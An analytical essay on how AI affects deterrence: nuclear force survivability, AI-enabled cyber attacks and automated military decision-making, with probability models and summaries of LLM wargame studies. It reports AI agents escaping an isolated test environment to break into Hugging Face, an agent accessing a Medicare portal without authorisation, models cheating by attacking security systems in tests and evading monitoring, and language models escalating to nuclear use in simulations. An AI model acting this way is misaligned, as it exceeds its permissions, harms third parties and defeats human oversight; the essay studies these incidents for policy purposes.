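A missile defence of the American mainland would have less than 30 minutes to detect a launch from Russia or China, track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them. AI could predict trajectories better and help tell warheads from decoys. It might also help engineers design lighter interceptors.

However, a system needs data on decoys to learn to recognise them, and the enemy controls most of that data. Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect rivals to hide their decoys or stage misleading missile tests. Decoys are also often much cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy says that the United States is discussing a system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop weapons that take other routes, such as Poseidon, the nuclear-powered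 torpedo that Russia is developing.

### Disrupting command and control

Nuclear command, control and communications is the network through which leaders learn of an attack and order a response. The US network has more than 150 systems, including early-warning satellites, radars and airborne command posts. AI could help an attacker track the mobile parts. AI would make little difference against a bunker 700 metres underground, which an attacker may be unable to destroy even after locating it.

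AI could most plausibly undermine nuclear deterrence through cyber attack, which is also the hardest route to assess. An intruder might blind early-warning systems or delay an order to fire. Winter-Levy thinks this would mainly allow time for attacks on the weapons themselves.

The attacker would have to stay undetected inside some of the world's best-protected networks. It could not test its malware on them, because a test might look like the start of a war. Redundant networks run different software, and some parts may not be digital at all. Silencing the leaders may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may order a nuclear response if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible after its leaders were dead.

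New technology can strengthen these networks too. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a constellation of 30,000 small communication satellites would keep about two dozen high above any point on Earth, and its owner could replace losses quickly. Such a constellation would be much harder to disable than the few large satellites that carry nuclear communications now.

### What it takes to destroy 200 launchers

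Suppose a state has 200 mobile launchers, each with one warhead, and an attacker destroys each launcher independently with probability s. The expected number of survivors is 200(1 − s), and the chance that none survives is s²⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Survivors on average | Chance that none survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 20 | less than one in a billion |
| 0.99 | 2 | about 13% |
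| 0.9997 | 0.06 | about 94% |

An attacker that is 99% effective against each launcher would still face retaliation 87% of the time. Even one warhead would do so much damage to a city that this risk should deter almost any government. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from NIDS, a Japanese defence institute, describes optimists who think even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly for this sort of reason.

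Missile defence changes the result more than its poor record against large attacks would suggest. If the defence stops each surviving missile with probability d, the chance that nothing gets through is

[1 − (1 − s)(1 − d)]²⁰⁰

If an attack has a 90% chance of destroying each of 200 missiles, and the defence has a 90% chance of intercepting each survivor, the chance that no missile gets through is about 13%, assuming the outcomes are independent. If the attack's chance of destroying each missile rises to 99%, the chance that none gets through rises to 82%. The attack would then miss two missiles on average, and a defence that 200 would overwhelm might cope with those two, though decoys on them would lower its chances.

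This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Launchers share designs, hiding methods and communication links, and an attacker might use a single AI system to look for all of them, so their chances of survival may be correlated. Suppose the system has a 98% chance of working perfectly and a 2% chance of encountering a disguise that hides half of the launchers. Each launcher still has a 99% chance of being destroyed, and two still survive on average. But the attacker destroys all of them 98% of the time and leaves 100 the other 2%. Correlation therefore makes a perfect strike much more likely, though a strike that fails leaves many more launchers intact.

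The attacker cannot measure that 2%, because it cannot rehearse the attack. If the true figure is 20%, the attacker has a one-in-five chance of facing 100 missiles. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty.

A defender should avoid relying on one kind of force. The Australian Naval Institute's *US sea-based nuclear deterrent in a new era* calls submarines the most survivable part of the American arsenal but also the most brittle, because losing one, or losing contact with it, takes away all its missiles at once. If an attacker has a 13% chance of destroying the launchers and an independent 25% chance of destroying the submarines, its chance of destroying both is about 3%. A successful attack on the command network would weaken that protection because it could disable both forces together.

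### The dispute over a new era

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) claims that technology is already undermining states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals. The abstract of a talk with the same title and thesis explains the mechanism: accurate weapons defeat hardened shelters, and remote sensing defeats concealment. The claim about hardening is hard to dispute, because missile silos don't move, but it has little to do with AI. The claim about concealment depends on whether sensors can beat countermeasures, and the evidence on submarines and disguised trucks is much less favourable to it. Lieber and Press conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce capabilities and avoid cutting its arsenal.

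Geist and Lohn (2018) looked ahead to 2040 in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a RAND paper based on expert workshops. In the abstract, which OODA Loop reproduces, they warn that AI could strain stability even with modest technical progress, partly because of how adversaries may perceive its capabilities. On this view, Lieber and Press's advice has a drawback, since better American counterforce gives Russia and China more to fear whether or not it would work.

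Edward Geist later put more weight on deception. According to a review by Karadeniz (2025), he argues in his 2023 book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, that the problem of reasoning under uncertainty makes total awareness impossible. The book also discusses the "fog of war machines" from RAND's study of future warfare, which would protect hidden missiles by making an attacker doubt what it sees. But such machines could also mislead the sensors that warn of an attack. AI could have a huge effect on stability even if retaliatory forces stay safe, according to the publisher's summary of Geist's book.

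Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive but think the race between measures and countermeasures could become less stable. Their main exception is progress so fast that rivals have no time to respond. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale 2026) treats a large AI lead as dangerous because a successful first strike could start and end a great-power war within hours. Much of this disagreement is about whether a state that is behind in AI can still protect its forces. Decoys and netting don't require advanced AI, so a lagging state could use them early. It would be less able to counter a sudden advance in hacking or a detection method nobody has thought of, which is one reason people who expect superintelligence worry about decisive advantage.

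### Reacting to a capability that may not exist

In the launcher calculation, a 13% chance of total success is far too low for a sane attacker, but a defender that learns it has a 13% chance of losing everything will be alarmed. The defender also cannot check the number, because it can count the rival's satellites but cannot see how well the software behind them works. New submarines and missiles take years to build, so a government has to respond to what the rival might have a decade from now.

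Some Chinese strategists already doubted, before the present wave of AI, that China's nuclear forces would survive an American first strike. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a proposed American space radar could track China's launchers persistently, but concluded that their survival was not guaranteed because the American arsenal was so large. The Carnegie Endowment's *Impact on Strategic Stability* (2018) reported that some Chinese strategists agreed with some Western scholars that the United States might be able to destroy all of China's nuclear forces in a first strike.

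A state worried about its nuclear forces can respond with decoys and quieter submarines, which make everybody safer. It can also build more warheads, plan to launch on warning, or let local commanders fire. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) expects states that trust their second-strike forces to take fewer dangerous risks with AI in nuclear systems than states that doubt them, though he concedes that there is hardly any evidence yet. He also describes "hype periods", early in a technology's life, when people think it works better than it does. A rival's exaggerated faith in its own AI might be as dangerous to the defender as a working system, because it could lead the rival to attack.

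Partial tracking can be dangerous too. Fetter and Sankaran note that if satellites can see launchers preparing to leave their bases, the attacker may think it has a last chance to hit them before they scatter. Knowing this, the defender has a reason to scatter them earlier, which the attacker may read as preparation for war.

### Narrow capabilities that merit limits

General progress in AI is a poor red line for protecting nuclear forces, because AI can improve at tasks such as conversation without getting better at detecting submarines. Most of the dangerous capabilities also require hardware or operations that a state could restrict directly.

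The case for a deterrent threat is strongest for intrusion into nuclear command networks. Such intrusion has no civilian use, and a threat against it would still let a rival develop general models. Compliance would be hard to monitor, however, because a state that finds foreign code in its network may be unable to tell whether the code is meant for spying or sabotage. Attacks on early-warning and nuclear communication satellites are easier to see. Fetter and Sankaran mention proposals for keep-out zones around these satellites, which would make an approach visible before any damage.

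Trailing missile submarines inside their bastions is a third candidate, and the United States would mainly have to restrain itself. Stefanick cites a study of China's submarines which suggests that Washington may need to limit its operations against missile submarines, even if this somewhat weakens its conventional advantage. That limit would be hard to keep to in wartime, when American crews would be hunting Chinese attack submarines in the same waters.

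Banning radar satellites is a poor option because conventional forces want them, businesses sell their images, and satellite surveillance helps states verify arms control agreements. Disguise and decoys are cheaper and don't require anyone else's consent. Horowitz suggests agreements on human involvement when AI is used in early warning, where the danger is a false alarm. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that nuclear states have no agreed definitions or rules for applying such a principle.

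Interceptors may be the most useful thing to limit, because they take years to deploy and other states can count them far more easily than they can assess an algorithm. Suppose AI gives a rival a 90% chance of destroying each launcher in the earlier example. If the rival also has a defence that stops 90% of the surviving missiles, its chance of escaping retaliation altogether is 13%, compared with less than one in a billion without the defence.

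## Can AI-enabled cyber attacks be deterred?

Cyber attacks were hard to deter long before AI could carry them out. One reason is that a government cannot count a rival's hacking tools the way it can count interceptors. Victims also struggle to find out who attacked them, and most attacks do too little harm to justify serious retaliation. AI makes small attacks cheaper, so there are more of them to deter. Its effects on attribution and on the secrecy of tools are mixed.

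### Attribution, secrecy and small harms

A state can punish an attacker only after attribution, which means establishing who was responsible. Hackers make this harder by routing attacks through other people's computers and copying each other's methods. Even a victim that is confident it knows who attacked may withhold its evidence, because publishing it could reveal how the victim spies on the attacker.

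An attacker's skill used to help show whether a government was behind an attack, since few groups without state backing could run a long and complicated operation. That clue is getting weaker. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports Google's view that AI helps attackers with few resources operate on the scale of a state. Google's analysts also saw both profit-seeking criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups using AI programs of the kind that security testers use, according to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026). They found one automated attack system on an exposed server, with notes in Russian and data from French websites. The notes are a clue to the operator's background, but they don't show whether the operator worked for a government.

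AI attack tools also create new evidence. They still leave recognisable traces in network traffic and code, although researchers expect later tools to be harder to spot. An attacker who rents a commercial model also sends every instruction through the provider's computers, and the provider may notice. That second source of evidence disappears if the attacker runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own machines.

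A state can display its missiles, but demonstrating a cyber weapon shows a rival which flaw to repair. The rival therefore has to take a threat to retaliate by hacking largely on trust. AI could ease this problem, because a state whose models find new flaws quickly loses less by revealing one, and it can publish its models' test results without revealing any. ETV Bharat reports Google figures of 22 zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker did not know about) in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. But defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, so a secret stock of flaws loses its value sooner.

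Small attacks are the hardest to deter. Stealing a file or taking a website down for a day doesn't justify a missile strike, and a rival can do such things hundreds of times, like the salami tactics Schelling described. O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers were faster and more persistent, at low cost, but used no new flaws. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, has said the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it has shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. Attribution hasn't sped up to match, so a victim may suffer many more attacks before it can blame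 anyone for the first.

### How far the models can get

Some of the best public evidence on AI hacking comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models. AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full control. It estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. AISI's report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* said in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

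A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulation focused on the computers that run industrial machinery, in 3 of 10 runs. No model had completed that simulation before.

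Suppose that a run succeeds only if all 32 steps do, and that each step has the same independent chance p of success. Then

P(finish) = p³²

If 30% of runs finish, the success rate per step is about 96.3%, and if 60% finish, it is about 98.4%. The success rate of the whole attack therefore doubled when the failure rate per step fell from 3.7% to 1.6%. At a success rate of 99.5% per step, 85% of runs would finish.

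Ten runs is a very small sample, however. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10, and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. If the two versions were equally good, chance could produce a gap this large in about a quarter of comparisons. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is further evidence that the improvement is real.

The steps are probably not equally hard either. If the model had a 96.3% chance of passing each step, the failed runs would have stopped after about 12 steps on average. AISI's figures imply that they got through nearly 18, which suggests that the model passed most of the early steps and then met a few that were much harder. An average success rate per step doesn't show these bottlenecks, and a defender would want to know where they are.

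Defenders can benefit from the same arithmetic. If better security reduced the chance of success at each step to 90%, only about 3% of attacks would succeed. An attacker who tried 20 times would still have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a full run of an AISI simulation cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that price, 20 runs would cost about $1,700. On a real network, though, each failure could alert the defenders. AISI's simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model began with access to the network. AISI says it cannot tell from these results whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

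OpenAI has made a stronger claim about a later model. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, the company classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability. A model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
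- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when a person gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI's experts found that Astra could break through the protections of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the tests, got more mixed results. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, says the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real, current software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened". In any case, a "Critical" rating is a developer's judgement that a model needs stronger safeguards, and it doesn't establish that Astra could shut down a power grid.

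In Irregular's tests, Astra succeeded in 52% of attempts at evasion tasks, and its predecessor in 51%. On this evidence, the ability to break in has grown much faster than the ability to avoid notice. This matters for deterrence because investigators have to know about an intrusion before they can find out who ordered it, though noticing it does not by itself identify who was responsible.

### When a state gives the orders

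In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude models for espionage. According to CNews, a Russian technology news site, the group attacked about 30 companies and the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. The security company F6 told CNews that nine government-aligned groups had used AI against Russian companies in 2026, while it had seen only isolated cases in 2025.

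It is less clear how many attacks now run without people. F6 said in October that it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack in real conditions. In November, Google said that it had for the first time found attackers using AI to discover and exploit flaws with no human involvement, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*. Full autonomy matters less for deterrence than it seems, because somebody still set the system up and benefits from what it steals. A threat can reach that person, or the government behind them, even if no human directed the individual steps.

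When a state orders a cyber attack, deterrence still depends on whether the expected punishment outweighs the expected net gain. AI lets the same staff run more operations at once, which makes a campaign more rewarding and less expensive, so deterring it takes a stronger threat. Threats of punishment were already weak against spying, because states spy on each other constantly and nobody expects a government to go to war over stolen files.

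A state can more easily threaten retaliation for sabotage than for espionage, but preparing for sabotage can look like espionage. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations* reports that many experts believe China is "pre-positioning" itself in rivals' critical infrastructure so that it could disrupt essential services in a war. Such access does no damage until someone uses it. If AI reduces the labour needed to gain and keep access, a state could hold it in far more networks than before.

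AI also gives governments a new excuse for cyber attacks. A government whose attack has been traced could claim that an experimental agent acted on its own, which would have sounded absurd before 2026.

### When nobody ordered the attack

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. In June an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. AISI, a government body, has also disclosed unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its own cyber tests, which covered seven models and 122 runs.

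A threat of retaliation would not have prevented these incidents, because nobody at OpenAI made a decision to enter the Medicare portal that a threat could have changed. But people did decide how well to isolate the agents and how closely to monitor them, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, based the lawsuit he filed against OpenAI in November on those decisions. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents and the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

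Liability therefore works like a deterrent threat, but the deterred act is carelessness. Let K be the cost of a precaution, d the amount by which it reduces the chance of a harmful incident, w the chance that an incident leads to a penalty, and F the size of that penalty. A developer that only weighs costs will take the precaution if

wdF > K

Suppose that better isolation costs a developer $10 million and cuts the chance of a serious breach from 10% to 2%. If half of all breaches lead to a penalty, the penalty has to exceed $250 million for the isolation to save the developer money. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from OpenAI, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). It would take 100,000 violations to reach $250 million. The state's other demands may matter more. It wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices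 and make the company give up profits from the conduct, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026).

Some evidence suggests that developers can influence d. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and its *Safety overview* (2026) concedes that Astra can sometimes evade monitoring when testers ask it to. Still, such a large gap between two models from one developer suggests that training choices make a large difference.

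The Medicare case shows how much liability depends on notification. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The access took place on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and sent a notice on 10 September to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office heard nine days later. The whole process took about three months, even though the two countries are friendly and the developer volunteered the information.

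Australian law did not require OpenAI to tell anyone. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged in parliament that reporting such incidents is voluntary, and said they would welcome a duty to report. Head Topics reports that the access did not break any current Australian law either. In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from an official review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one recommendation that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Another is to examine a criminal offence of failing to prevent such incidents.

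Liability and notification can work against each other. A company that expects a large fine for every incident it finds has a reason not to search billions of old runs. Australia plans to give some protection from penalties to companies that report in time, which should help, but companies that don't search will still have no incidents to report. Placing independent experts inside the companies could reduce that problem, and an Australian parliamentary committee recommended doing so, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

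A hotline could help keep governments from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese military network during a crisis, Beijing might think an attack had begun, and a prompt explanation from Washington could prevent a response. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. But a hotline helps only if the government using it knows what happened, and there is no sign that even OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach in the first weeks after it. The other government also has to believe the explanation, which is hard because a state that had ordered the intrusion would call it an accident too.

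A state could try to remove that excuse by treating every attack from a rival's AI companies as the rival's own. This would give the rival's government a strong reason to regulate them. But it would also make deliberate attacks harder to deter, because it would raise r, the chance that the rival is punished even if it doesn't choose to attack. In the earlier example, the threat of a loss above 200 was enough to deter a rival that saw a one-in-four chance of retaliation. If the rival also sees a one-in-ten chance of punishment for an accident, the threatened loss must exceed 333.

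A better rule would hold a government responsible for what it does after an incident. If it helps to stop the agent, shares the records and makes the company pay for the damage, the victim has little reason to retaliate. The threat of retaliation can influence whether a government chooses to do these things. For the unauthorised acts themselves, liability before an incident and notification after it are more useful than threats.

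### The model, the attack or the damage

A deterrent threat against AI-enabled hacking could target possession of a capable model, the attack itself, or the attack's effects on critical infrastructure such as power and water.

| Object of the threat | Does it cover unauthorised acts? | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possession of the model | Yes, if no one has the model | Comparable models soon become available to anyone |
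| The attack | Only if someone could have prevented them | Attacks are frequent, and the attacker is often unknown |
| Effects on critical infrastructure | Yes, but the victim has to distinguish accident from intent | The threat is carried out only after serious damage |

Possession of frontier models is the least promising target for deterrence. The Decoder reports that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by about seven months on AISI's 32-step attack. A threat that kept a rival from ever having a frontier model would therefore delay its access to a given level of hacking ability by less than a year, unless developers stopped releasing weights. It would also deprive the rival of a tool for finding and repairing flaws in its own software. Some of these threats would be aimed at criminals, who have no territory or infrastructure that a state could threaten.

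Protecting the strongest models from theft is a more modest aim. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts compared possible ways to make AI more secure and ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important. Theft is a deliberate act by an identifiable kind of rival, so a threat could influence the decision to steal. But deterring theft wouldn't stop a rival from training a comparable model itself.

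A threat aimed at attacks in general fails for the opposite reason, because it covers too much. If a government promises to punish every AI-enabled intrusion, rivals and criminals will cross its red line every day, and each unanswered attack will make the promise less believable. The government would also have to prove that the attacker used AI, even though the harm is the same either way. Denial suits these attacks better because many of the flaws involved are already known. The Australian Government's *Policy Advisory* names old systems and poor security habits among the weaknesses that frontier AI makes more dangerous. Experts quoted in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) argue that established security controls can largely contain hacking by AI agents. AISI's simulations were undefended, so they neither confirm nor refute this.

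Damage to critical infrastructure is the clearest red line. A blackout is hard to hide, rare enough for a government to respond each time, and equally serious whether people or software caused it. Severe harm also makes a threat of retaliation more believable and justifies a long investigation. Like any threat that punishes only the use of AI, this one lets the rival keep its models.

However, a rival can prepare a major attack without crossing the line. It can gain access to a hundred power stations and do no harm until a war starts, when the threat of further punishment may do little to deter it. Defenders therefore have to find and remove that access themselves. The line would also be less clear for an accident than for a deliberate attack. If an escaped agent cut off a city's water, the victim could first demand that the developer's government shut the agent down and open its records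 within hours.

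## Does AI in military decision-making make threats more credible or crises more dangerous?

A government can give a rival hours to shut down an escaped agent only if its own automated defences have not already hit back. Armed forces want AI to detect and respond to attacks faster than people can. This could make their threats more credible, because a rival has less reason to hope that frightened leaders will fail to act. It could also make a crisis more dangerous, because people have less time to notice a false alarm or find out whether the other side meant to attack.

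### The case for automatic retaliation

A threat to retaliate is often doubtful because carrying it out would hurt the state that made it. Firing back does not restore a destroyed city and may bring a second attack, so a rival may bet that the surviving leaders will hold their fire. If retaliation is automatic, the rival can't count on that restraint, because nobody has to make the decision after the attack. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible for this reason.

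Automating retaliation strengthens deterrence most when a rival doubts that retaliation would otherwise come. In the earlier example, a rival that saw a one-in-four chance of retaliation was deterred only by threatened losses above 200. Making retaliation certain lowers that threshold to 50. But if the rival already thought retaliation 90% likely, automation only lowers the threshold from 56 to 50, and nuclear retaliation would inflict losses far above either figure. Rivals usually already expect a nuclear power to retaliate for an attack on its own territory, so automation adds little there. The large gain comes in extended deterrence, where a state threatens to retaliate on an ally's behalf, but few governments would let a machine start a nuclear war over another country's territory.

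A state that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war has more reason to automate retaliation. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for retaliating after its leadership was dead, because of that fear. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American officials, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, discuss why Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States doesn't. Secure submarines reduce that need because they give a country time to find a surviving leader.

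The rival also has to know that the system exists and is switched on. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a Soviet doomsday machine deters nobody because Moscow has not yet announced it. Outsiders cannot see a software setting, so its owner can change it without their knowing. Players in the wargame behind RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) still used such settings as signals, giving their weapons more or less autonomy to show resolve. The game also suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. This fits the older practice of stationing troops where an attacker would have to kill them, since destroying a drone kills no one. But RAND also found that allies and rivals may not read a switch to uncrewed systems as a weaker commitment.

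### What false alarms cost

A machine that always retaliates also retaliates after a false warning. Suppose that on an ordinary day the chance of a real nuclear attack is one in a million, the chance of a false alarm is one in 100,000, and the system never misses a real attack. The chance that a given warning is real is then

P(real | warning) = 0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.00001) ≈ 9%

so about ten warnings in eleven are false. Human review changes the results as follows, if a proper check catches 90% of false alarms but also wrongly rejects 10% of real attacks.

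| Who decides | One mistaken launch about every | Real attacks answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The machine alone | 270 years | 100% |
| An officer who checks every warning | 2,700 years | 90% |
| An officer who checks three warnings in ten | 375 years | 97% |

The first officer makes mistaken launches a tenth as likely and barely weakens the threat, since a 90% chance of nuclear retaliation should deter almost as well as certainty. The second officer shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. This bias removes most of the safety benefit, although the government can still say that a human made every decision.

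These figures are for ordinary days. In a crisis, the daily chance of a real attack might rise to one in 1,000. If false alarms stayed as rare as before, 99% of warnings would be real. But in a crisis both sides move their forces and jam each other's sensors, which could cause more false alarms. If the daily chance of a false alarm also rose to one in 1,000, half the warnings would be false. Nobody has enough data from nuclear crises to measure the false-alarm rate during one.

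A high rate of false alarms also weakens deterrence, because it raises r, the chance that the rival is struck even if it complies.

### Escalation at machine speed

The danger may be more immediate in cyber conflict, where software already acts within seconds. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has warned that automated exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene, The Straits Times reported in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

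In a simple model of escalation, each side's software answers every hostile act with one g times as strong. After n responses, the intensity is gⁿ times that of the first act. If g is 1.2 and each response takes ten seconds, the intensity rises about 240-fold in five minutes. If an officer has to approve each response and takes an hour, the same rise takes 30 hours, which leaves time for the two governments to talk. But if g is 0.9, the exchange dies down, and faster software ends it sooner.

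Speed is therefore dangerous mainly when the software is set to retaliate with more force than the attack used, or when it misjudges the attack. A side that means to respond in proportion but overestimates every attack by 20% has a g of 1.2.

In the RAND wargame, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The team also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals in a crisis, particularly signals of de-escalation. If a commander holds fire for a day to offer the enemy a way out, the enemy's targeting system may register only a pause in the firing. RAND called the study exploratory, and it dealt with conventional conflict. One wargame can show how escalation might happen, but not how likely it is.

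Automation also makes intent harder to judge. An escaped agent can already look like a deliberate attack, and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, also quoted by The Straits Times, points out that an intruder could take over an autonomous system. If the target were a nuclear command network, the victim's leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

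### Language models in simulated wars

Computers had a reputation for escalating wargames well before language models existed. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) note in *Human vs. Machine* that when the US military first replaced human players with computer models, play became more "rational" but nuclear use also became more common.

The first widely cited test of how language models make military decisions used systems from 2023 that are now obsolete. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of one model each run a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Each day, every copy wrote down its reasoning in private and chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The team ran ten games for each of five models in each of three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyber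 attack. It scored each action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

No model de-escalated significantly over the 14 days, and all of them built up their armed forces. GPT-3.5's average score in the neutral scenario rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks made up 0.21% of its actions there, but with eight countries acting every day, that came to 1.2 attacks per game. GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, was the most violent model, and about 7% of its actions were nuclear. Some of this may have been confusion rather than aggression, since a model picking at random from 27 actions would choose any given one 3.7% of the time.

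Rivera and colleagues had no human players to compare with their models. Lamparth and colleagues recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government or academia, who worked in 48 teams to advise an American president during a fictional crisis near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for using a new AI weapon to protect an aircraft carrier group from Chinese militia boats. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams recommended a response. Lamparth and colleagues also had language models simulate such teams, running 80 games for each set-up.

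GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. These counts may overstate the resemblance, because a match means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, and 48 teams are too few to reveal small differences. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, so they did not simply escalate more, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon handle targeting.

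The models were poor at imitating disagreement. Their simulated discussions had what the researchers call a "farcical harmony", and describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation with China. This may be because protecting American lives ranked higher.

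### Newer models and the rules of the game

Payne repeated the exercise with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. These models are much more capable than those of 2023, though their developers have since released stronger ones. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and announced what it would do. It then chose its real action from 30 options ranging from total surrender to all-out nuclear war, and this action could differ from the announcement. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had moved.

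Over 21 games and 329 turns, the newer models were far more likely to use nuclear weapons than most of the older ones had been. They used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Credibility did not prevent escalation when two copies of Claude played each other. Each rated the other's signals as highly credible, but they still reached nuclear use by the fourth turn.

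But the rules rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference in escalation, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. Mutual destruction ended a game only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war in the same turn. A human player trying to win might also have escalated under those rules, but no humans played for comparison. The prompts also described one leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. The 95% figure is therefore a poor guide to what these models would do if the consequences resembled those of a real nuclear war.

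The effect of deadlines is more informative, because the basic rules stayed the same. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight, and its median peak on the 1,000-point escalation scale rose from 175, around the level of nuclear posturing, to 900, above the threshold for threatening strategic strikes. Opponents that had learned to predict restraint failed to anticipate the escalation. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the two effects, but a model that looks cautious in one test may behave differently in the next.

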